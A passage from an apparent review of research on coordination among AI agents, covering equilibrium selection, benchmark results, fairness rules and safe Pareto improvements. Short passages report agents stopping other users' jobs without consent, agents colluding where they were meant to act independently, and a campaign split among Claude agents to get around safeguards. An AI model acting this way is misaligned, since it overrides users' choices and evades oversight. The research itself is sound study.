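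A contest can break a tie because all the agents see the result, and an agent that accepted the test beforehand has little excuse to keep fighting. But the dispute then shifts to which test to use, and each agent again has a favourite. No user had agreed that performance should decide the question, or that an agent could concede on their behalf.

### Eighteen agents, one name

Copies of a model that see the same situation tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will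 have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

Clashing names are easy to fix, but the same tendency can stop agents from dividing up work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on how well identical agents can do. Two agents must clear eight targets. At each step, they each pick one at the same time, without messages, and they clear a target only if exactly one of them picks it. If both choose from the same probabilities, they do best by giving every target a probability of 1/8, and they then pick different targets 7/8 of the time. Each success removes two targets, so the chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. A better model cannot beat this limit unless something makes the two agents' probabilities differ.

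Yuan and colleagues then gave two copies of a Qwen model ten steps to clear the eight targets. In half of the comparison below, the agents had to pick different targets, and in the other half they had to pick the same one.

| How each agent reasons | Success when they must differ | Success when they must match |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on what it sees** | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| **Predicts its partner and responds** | 72.7% | 86.7% |
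| **Works out a division of labour and takes the part that fits its role** | 99.3% | 100% |

These collisions are failures of equilibrium selection. Any division of the targets would work, but both agents choose the same share. Predicting the partner helps them separate but makes them worse at meeting, since each has to guess which of several equally obvious targets the other will choose. One agent was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower", but the labels helped little until the agents also had a way to use them to divide the targets. When the models' choices had no randomness, agents with labels alone never cleared all eight targets.

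Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast across more models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They paired copies of 13 models in one-round games without messages, and told each copy that its partner ran the same model. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, 1 meant the best joint outcome, and −1 the worst. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored above 0 when the copies had to make the same choice but below −0.5 when they had to make different choices. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the games. The researchers did not test those two in larger groups, where most of the open-weight models scored below 0.

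Letting agents take turns often removes the problem. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five players sit in a ring and each needs the two forks it shares with its neighbours. If all five pick up one fork and wait for the other, nobody eats. GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of runs when all the agents acted at once and in none when they acted one at a time. But Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of runs even when the agents took turns.

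Identical choices can also exhaust a resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Flooding may be the only equilibrium here, as defection is in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. That would be true if an agent gets more jobs through by asking more often, whatever the others do. Capping each agent's requests would then help more than a better way of choosing among equilibria.

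### Building one program together

Anthropic's swarms did well on work that needed little coordination because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' results. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Running Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21. The swarm used about four times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the parts that the solo agents searched. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

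Building a single program is harder, because each agent's changes have to fit with everyone else's. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to make an online text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents added to the game by opening pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much code they shared. The code-sharing score was 0 for an agent that worked only in files nobody else touched, and near 1 for an agent that mostly made small additions to other agents' files.

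The fraction of pull requests that were merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with fairly high code sharing.

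Working in separate files is in effect a convention that each file has one owner. It prevents collisions but gives up most of the benefit of working together. The older models chose overlapping pieces of work, which is a selection failure, and abandoned changes instead of repairing them, which is poor follow-through. Appointing a chief executive or prescribing a set of teams made little difference, and all the games were bad. Smaller groups also struggle. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

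### When nobody sets priorities

The agents in Anthropic's game project all had the same goal, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) serve different users. The paper compares three arrangements: a coordinator (one agent that serves everyone), a silent team (one agent per user, with no messages between agents), and a talking team (one agent per user, with messages allowed). Its 77 scenarios cover four environments: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging software changes. All but the three merge-queue scenarios make up MAMUBench, a benchmark that Paliskara and colleagues are releasing for other researchers.

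In the budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, but there are not enough tokens to run every job. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable total.

| | Coordinator | Talking team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

One scenario shows how a team can score so low. Four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, the tokens run out after a little over five hours, when most jobs are about a third done and hardly any have finished. Rosa has told her agent that her work, which needs 90 million tokens, can wait until Friday. Omar is happy to lose as many of his routine checks as necessary.

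Doing nothing is not an equilibrium here, because an agent could help its own user without anyone else's cooperation. Nadia, a third researcher, has 40 jobs with one worker process each. Her agent could pause 30 and put four workers on each of the other ten. If four workers are four times as fast as one, those ten jobs would finish in under four hours without using tokens any faster than before. An agent that overlooks this has failed at something simpler than equilibrium selection. Deciding which user should give way is an equilibrium selection problem, because each would prefer that someone else did.

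Many agents never reached that decision. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took at least one action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol agents, it fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues link the lower scores of larger teams to this inactivity, to late starts and especially to tokens used on jobs that never finished.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher on total value than other runs of the same scenario, but the affected users had not agreed to it.

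Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. It helped even when the lead could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But the comparison is not entirely even, because every lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

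The merge queue helps to separate the effect of a leader from that of a common ranking. Four users each want a software change tested and merged before a deadline, and there is not enough testing time for all four. In the hardest scenario, teams captured these shares of the best achievable value:

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | 79% | 79% |
| **Talking team** | 65% | 55% |
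| **Team with a lead but no further guidance** | 38% | 44% |
| **Team that knows the release manager's order of priority** | 97% | 67% |
| **The same, and the last in the order must stand down** | 83% | 95% |
| **Team with a lead, an order of priority and the last change cut** | 95% | 96% |

An unguided lead agent made matters worse, while a shared order of priority helped both models even without a lead. This is the study's best evidence that selection was part of the problem, since the agents could already test and merge changes but had no common rule for who should go first. The order also gave them information about the value of one another's work, which may explain part of the gain. The results with an order come from only four or five runs per scenario, and the two models needed different instructions to do their best.

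Safety checks can suffer from the same lack of ownership. Teams of agents meet safety standards less often than single agents do, and Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to look for faults in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a fault or treat it as somebody else's job. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

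Large teams can work with very little structure if everyone has the same goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led 999 helpers, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, Claude's first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what had been done. With a record of claims, each agent can see which tasks are taken, which prevents the collisions that identical agents are prone to. But the record doesn't settle whose work to sacrifice when users compete, which this team never had to decide.

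### Messages that do not change what agents do

The clinic environment shows that being able to communicate sometimes makes agents do worse. Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and each patient's agent has to find a slot before a deadline by moving a routine appointment, then rebook the displaced patient. Between 17 and 52 agents share the calendar and a set of patient notes. A patient's details arrive together in some scenarios and over several calls in others.

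Paliskara and colleagues ran some models both in silent teams and in teams that could exchange messages. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients when silent and 69.5% when talking. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6-terra did better with messages, by about three percentage points. The silent agents could still read one another's patient notes, which may explain why messages added so little.

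Most of Opus 5's failures had little to do with choosing among equilibria. When details were scattered and a patient missed the deadline, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the booking had them all by its last action in 57%. Opus 5's agents often booked a later day when the clinic's situation called for moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended instead to offer a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Missing information was a bigger part of the problem for Sonnet 5, since a single agent held all the facts at some point in fewer than half of its failures.

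Three instructions fixed most of this: always book an urgent patient for the same day, act on information relayed by someone else, and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all 24 clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both results beat the coordinator's. The instructions cover how each agent should do its own job, not which of several joint plans the agents should follow.

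The problem with group orders and bookings was timing. In each scenario one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the test is whether the final order respects it. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the talking teams did. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs it had not reached that agent's working context by checkout. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Letting only a team lead check out, the remedy that had worked for the computing budget, fixed 47%, barely more than a plain rerun.

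Discussion can also fail even when every agent has read the messages. Anthropic split the facts about a decision among four agents so that the evidence they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Making agents more willing to believe one another would help here but could hurt when a source is lying. In a separate test, Sonnet models' accuracy dropped to 62% as a source lied more often, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

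### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-known recent incidents involved unwanted coordination rather than a failure to coordinate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) reviews three prominent cases. In two of them, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic worked together in settings where they were meant to act independently. In the third, a hacking group split a spying campaign among Claude agents to get around safeguards. But Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because training agents to compete or to resist manipulation could lead to more conflict.

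Reports of agents getting in one another's way are smaller in scale. One is the case of the three robotaxis that blocked a street in Austin. Another, PHP Boy Scout's *They share a disk* (2026), describes a developer running a dozen agent sessions on one computer. The sessions all wrote to the same disk, and the developer built a crude alarm to find out which ones were interfering with others' work. Anthropic says that behaviour it saw in real use inspired its experiment with the three programming languages, but it gives no details of the original case.

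The small number of public cases is weak evidence about how common such failures are. When an agent gives up on a job, or another agent overwrites its change, the user may see only an unfinished task and never learn that other agents were involved.

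## Disagreement over which equilibrium is good

Selecting an equilibrium is harder when players prefer different ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, each player has a reason to hold out for its favourite and to hide that it would accept the other.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players rank them differently. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

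Bach or Stravinsky has symmetric payoffs, so the obvious compromise is to follow a coin toss that both players can see. All the usual rules of fairness rank this at least as high as any other outcome. When the payoffs are not symmetric, those rules can conflict.

### Four rules of fairness

In the asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues use, the row player cares much more about Bach than the column player cares about Stravinsky.

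| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players can follow a public lottery that picks Bach with probability *p*. The row player's expected payoff is then 2 + 2*p*, and the column player's is 2 − *p*. A player's gain is its payoff minus what it would get if the two failed to agree, which is 0 here.

| Rule | Best outcome | Chance of Bach | Payoffs |
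|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Highest total payoff | 100% | 4, 1 |
| **Nash** | Highest product of the two gains | 50% | 3, 1.5 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Each player gets the same share of the most it could gain, and that share is as large as possible | 50% | 3, 1.5 |
| **Equal gains (egalitarian)** | The smaller gain is as large as possible | 0% | 2, 2 |

The total gain is 4 + *p*, which is highest when the players always go to Bach. The smaller gain is 2 − *p*, which is highest when they never do. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the gains, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = ½. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is 4 for the row player and 2 for the column player. At *p* = ½, each gets three-quarters of that maximum. The two rules agree here only by coincidence. If Bach were worth 5 to the row player, the players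 would go there 67% of the time under the Nash rule and 55% under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

People can reasonably defend any of these rules, partly because they disagree about whether it makes sense to compare one person's gains with another's. Halving all of the row player's payoffs does not change that player's choices. But it makes the totals at the two concerts equal, so the utilitarian rule no longer favours Bach. It also switches the equal-gains rule from Stravinsky to an even lottery. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still give an even lottery, because they do not depend on the scale of either player's payoffs.

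Fairness rules still help exclude some equilibria. For example, if one equilibrium gives two agents payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, none of the four rules favours the second outright. Disagreement arises over the equilibria that remain.

Suppose the row player's agent follows the utilitarian rule and the column player's agent follows the equal-gains rule. The first goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, so both get 0. This failure can happen without selfishness. If the agents swapped rules, each would go to the concert that the other's principal prefers, and both would still get 0. If the row player's agent keeps the utilitarian rule but the column player's agent follows the Nash rule, the first always goes to Bach and the second follows the coin flip. They meet half the time, for average payoffs of 2 and 0.5. Both would have done better if either agent had adopted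 the other's rule.

### Training agents on different rules

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where principals train their agents separately on incompatible welfare functions. They tested its effects in four repeated games. Two of these, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game (where two agents collect coins on a grid), each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky above and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, are bargaining problems.

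In the asymmetric Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They can take the "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together. The "disagreement" coin is red or blue, and only the agent of that colour can take it. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but one agent benefits more than the other. A welfare function that penalises inequality has a higher value when the agent that benefits less sometimes gets to take a disagreement coin.

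The researchers used two training methods. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent takes into account how its changes will affect what the other agent learns, and nobody specifies a welfare function. The second method, amTFT, is a form of tit-for-tat that starts from a chosen welfare function. It trains a pair of cooperative strategies that maximise this function, and a punishment strategy that an agent switches to when its partner departs from its cooperative strategy.

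In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. The table gives the scores of tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

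| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: total | Second agent: total with inequality penalty | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total with inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Giving the agents different welfare functions was disastrous in one pairing (0.12) but harmless when the agents swapped functions (0.92). The conflict probably arises only if the agent that benefits less takes disagreement coins and its partner does not accept this. With the functions swapped, the partner would accept it, but the agent that benefits less would not take the coins. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

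Their remedy is to make an agent flexible by giving it a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. When its partner seems to be following a different function on the list, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing the partner. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function on the list. In the worst pairing, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first agent flexible raised it to 0.91. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

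The drawback is that a flexible agent follows a stubborn agent's rule. Each principal would therefore like its own agent to be stubborn and the other's to be flexible, which resembles the game of Chicken. The agents' task was also easier than it would be in practice, because they knew each other's payoffs and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable functions by hand. The agents were small neural networks playing simple games, so the experiments show how such a disagreement can arise but not how often it would arise between agents based on language models.

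### Different beliefs about a threat

Agents that agree on what is fair can still clash because they hold different beliefs. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before seeing evidence about the case at hand. Agents from different developers may start from different priors. Torges notes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that an agent's prior could depend on the random numbers that start its training, or on which other agents it happened to train with.

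In Clifton's example, a threatener demands resources from a target and says it will do something terrible if the target refuses. The threatener may have committed itself to carrying out the threat, or it may be bluffing. Suppose the target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability *q*, it expects to lose 100*q* by refusing, so it gives in only if *q* is above 0.2.

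Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for the threatener too, so it binds itself only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose the threatener believes that the target's *q* is 0.4, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the target's *q* is really 0.1, so the target expects to lose only 10 by refusing, and it refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat and the target loses 100, even though each agent acted sensibly given what it believed.

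This happens only when the threshold lies between the two figures. If both agents had used 0.4, the target would have given in. If both had used 0.1, the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no threat. Either shared figure prevents the disaster, though a high one makes extortion succeed. The target prefers 0.1 and the threatener 0.4, so choosing a shared prior is itself a bargaining problem.

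The agents cannot just average their reported probabilities, because the target would gain by reporting a low one. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on how their agents will form beliefs in dangerous encounters. The developers would choose a loss function, a formula for how badly a probability fits a set of data. Both agents would then adopt the probability that best fits the data they have both seen. If they share records of 50 similar threats, and 20 were real, the best fit under the usual squared-error formula is 20/50, or 0.4.

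Developers would have to decide which data count before anyone knows which side the answer will favour. If they counted only the ten most recent threats, for example, just one might be real, which would give an estimate of 0.1. Clifton suggests that a threatener might choose to use the procedure if it suspects that the two sides' beliefs differ.

### Could more capable agents settle it themselves?

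Torges argues that bargaining skill would not be enough to prevent conflict. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. Torges thinks even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to avoid war, because rationality alone does not single out one fair settlement or one reasonable prior.

Even a rational agent may reject an offer that is better than war if it has committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it. It could have acquired this commitment in training, by imitating people, or from overseers who wanted to commit before a rival did. If the two sides disagree about which offers are unfair, war can follow even though both wanted to avoid it.

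Torges also describes a regress. When two agents disagree about fairness, any method for choosing between their rules will favour one of them. They therefore have to bargain over the method, and then over how to choose a method, so that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". The Claude agents that fought over one program's language ran into a small version of this when one of them proposed a test that it expected to win.

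Torges considers the reply that reasonable agents may converge by argument. They could discuss which principles a fair settlement should satisfy until they find some that both can accept. Torges doubts that developers can count on this, because training may not favour agents that reason this way. The agents may also have committed to incompatible rules before they are capable of such a discussion.

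Because of the regress, intelligence does not guarantee agreement, but agreement may still be likely. People with different ideas of fairness often reach deals without first settling those differences. The stakes can also shrink as the argument becomes more abstract. In the version of the game where Bach is worth 5 to the row player, choosing the Nash rule over the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule changes the players' payoffs by only about 0.4 and 0.1, while failing to agree would lower them by at least 3.6 and 1.3. Both players then have good reason to compromise, although they still have to work out who gives way.

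Experiments with people somewhat support Torges's worry. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which average offers from students at Western universities ranged from 42% to 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that pair people from different cultures find that they cooperate less than people from the same culture do. Torges calls this weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could also explain it.

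### Making a clash less costly

Another approach reduces the damage the disagreement does without resolving it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament lets a representative, who could be a person or an AI agent, decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

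| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army, whatever the other country does, so both representatives will raise one. This leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If each representative plays for the equilibrium its own country prefers, both demand the desert and the countries go to war, with a payoff of −3 each.

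Now suppose the parliaments forbid their representatives to raise an army. They also tell the representatives to treat the outcome in which both demand the desert unarmed as worth −3 each, although it is really worth 1 each. The representatives then face the same numbers as in the top-left cells, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, both countries get what they would have got before.

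Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as before. Each parliament makes its new instructions conditional on the other parliament doing the same, because otherwise an armed country could take advantage of an unarmed one.

The parliaments do not need to know how their representatives choose an equilibrium. If both representatives always insist on the desert, each country's payoff rises from −3 to 1. If they play the mixed equilibrium, in which each makes the demand a quarter of the time, they clash once in 16 encounters and the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The representatives are no better at selecting an equilibrium and clash as often as before, but each clash does much less harm.

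The parliaments could instead toss a coin for the desert, but they might not agree to it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if each side expects the other to back down, both will think they have something to lose from a coin toss. Each side also has an incentive to claim that it expects this, even if it doesn't. A safe Pareto improvement benefits both sides whatever they expect, as long as the new instructions don't change how the agents play.

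This proviso rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agents never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Real agents might violate the second assumption. For example, an agent might demand the desert more often because it knows an unarmed clash is harmless.

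Principals could cause the same problem by choosing more aggressive agents once clashes are less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. One safeguard it is studying is for a party to join such an arrangement only if the other side demands no more than it would have if that party hadn't joined.

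The group also describes a version that could help with threats. A developer gives its agent a surrogate goal, an added aversion to something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless object. The agent gives in to threats against the object as readily as it would to threats against things its principal cares about. If the object is slightly easier to threaten, the threatener will target it instead. If the two agents then misjudge each other's beliefs and the threatener carries out its threat, the principal loses only the object. In another version, agents that fail to reach a deal accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

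### Choosing among the improvements

The principals still have to choose what will replace the costly outcome. Suppose the two parliaments can replace war with any achievable outcome. They could give the desert to the first country, which is worth 2 to that country and 0 to the other, or to the second country, with the payoffs reversed. Either outcome is better for both countries than war, which gives each −3, but each parliament prefers the one that favours its own country. If both insist, their instructions do not match, and the representatives play the original game with armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this difficulty, now known as the SPI selection problem.

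*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that can read each other's code. In its example, two assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant might demand its own principal's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way.

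DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program keep its original demand but add a fallback, which is a set of outcomes it would accept if the demands clash. If they do clash and the two sets overlap, the programs settle on an outcome in the overlap. A program can safely include any outcome that gives the other side no more than the other side would have got by conceding completely, because including it doesn't reward harder bargaining. Conceding completely is worth 1 here, so both programs can include the third slot, and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

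More generally, each player gets at least as much as it would in the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for it. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row player therefore gets at least 2 and the column player at least 1, instead of the 0 that both get when each insists on its own rule. They could get exactly 2 and 1 by going to Bach together a third of the time, to Stravinsky together a third of the time, and to separate concerts the rest of the time.

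The players may do no better than this minimum. The two assistants can end up with a total payoff of 2 when 4 was possible, because they still disagree about who should get the better slot. The result also assumes that principals choose their programs independently, that the programs can read each other's code exactly, and that no principal expects others to punish its willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers these assumptions open questions. It also thinks the published algorithm needs revision, because the algorithm offers the fallback even to an opponent that has bargained harder in response.

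Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine actions per player, and measured how often safe Pareto improvements exist and how often players would disagree about which one to adopt. One method they tested was to change what the agents value, as the parliaments do. Another was a token game, in which the agents choose moves that mean nothing in themselves and the principals commit in advance to the outcome of each combination of moves. In a third, the principals could also commit to paying each other.

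| Method | Games with an improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same improvement | Both can gain but prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing what the agents value** | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| **Token game with payments** | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but most of the added improvements benefit only one player. When both players can gain, they prefer different improvements in 63% of games with payments, compared with about 3% when the principals only change what their agents value. Random payoffs are a crude model of real encounters, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the exact percentages.

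Even payments between players do not help in some games. In one version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6, so payments cannot make a safe improvement possible.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell an outsider a contract that pays out if the agents crash in a token game. The agents play this token game, and the players commit to both swerving in the real game whatever the result. If the token game ends in a crash, each player pays the outsider 12, which leaves the player with −9, the same as in a real crash. After any other result, the players pay each other whatever is needed to match its payoffs. The agents' incentives therefore stay the same. The players gain what the outsider pays in advance for the contract.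 If the outsider expects each agent to dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6 if the agents do play that way. The players still have to agree on how to split the payment.

These methods are useful only if someone adopts them before agents make commitments that rule them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer forbidding its AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it cannot reach anyone to approve the change. The group expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident of this. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements, even with a good deal of explanation.

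## Whether learning leads agents to a good equilibrium

Agents that meet repeatedly can fix some mismatches by adapting to one another. If the shopper's agent switches format after a failed sale and the shop's agent does not, the next sale goes through. But agents that learn can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another, so someone may still need to choose an equilibrium for them. Which equilibrium they reach on their own depends on what they expect at the start, how they learn and how much they lose from a failed attempt.

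### Basins of attraction

In the earlier Stag Hunt, where a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, an agent does best to hunt stag only if its partner will do so with probability above 3/4. In a simple form of best-response learning, two agents play this game for many rounds. Each starts with an estimate of the probability that its partner will hunt stag. In each round, it picks the action with the higher expected payoff, then moves its estimate towards what it saw its partner do.

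If both estimates start above 3/4, both agents hunt stag, and seeing each other do so raises the estimates further. If both start below 3/4, both agents hunt hare forever. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on which agent changes its action first. Suppose each agent's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 1 when the other hunts stag and a tenth of the way towards 0 when the other hunts hare. Agents that start at 0.9 and 0.5 are at about 0.73 and 0.6 after two rounds, so both hunt hare from then on. Agents that start at 0.95 and 0.7 are at about 0.77 and 0.76 after two rounds, so both hunt stag from then on.

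The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a given learning process leads to it. If the agents here learn in very small steps, and every pair of starting estimates is equally likely, the stag equilibrium's basin covers only one-twelfth of those pairs, and the rest lead to hare.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that basins of attraction depend on payoffs that occur in neither equilibrium. Suppose the stag gores a lone hunter, who gets −5 instead of 0. The payoffs in both equilibria stay the same, but an agent now needs to be 89% sure that its partner will hunt stag, instead of 75%, for hunting stag to be worthwhile.

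### Rare mistakes and the very long run

Real learners sometimes make mistakes or try something new. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies populations in which agents never stop doing so. A population that has settled on either equilibrium of the Stag Hunt would stay there forever if no one deviated. Because some agents continue to deviate, the population eventually moves to the other equilibrium and later back again, so the question is how much time it spends at each.

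Suppose ten agents each hunt with all the others in every round. Each chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, but 1% of the time it does the opposite by mistake. When everyone hunts stag, three mistakes in the same round are enough to tip the population to hare, which happens about once in 8,800 rounds. Tipping it back takes eight mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 230 trillion rounds. The population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, even if it starts by hunting stag.

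As mistakes become rarer, the share of time at the hare equilibrium approaches 100%. In other symmetric games with two actions and two such equilibria, long-run play also settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the other is better for everyone. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 for players who see only part of the record of past play. Theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not approach zero as the mistake rate does.

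*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites the economist Glenn Ellison's observation that random errors may take an extremely long time to move a population from one equilibrium to another, though the wait can be shorter if the population can move in a series of small steps. With 100 agents instead of ten, leaving the stag equilibrium takes 25 mistakes in the same round. At one billion rounds a second, that would happen about once in 27 billion years. In a large population, the starting point therefore matters far more than the long-run prediction.

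That calculation assumes that the agents make mistakes independently, but copies of one AI model may not. A faulty update to a quarter of the agents could cause all 25 mistakes at once.

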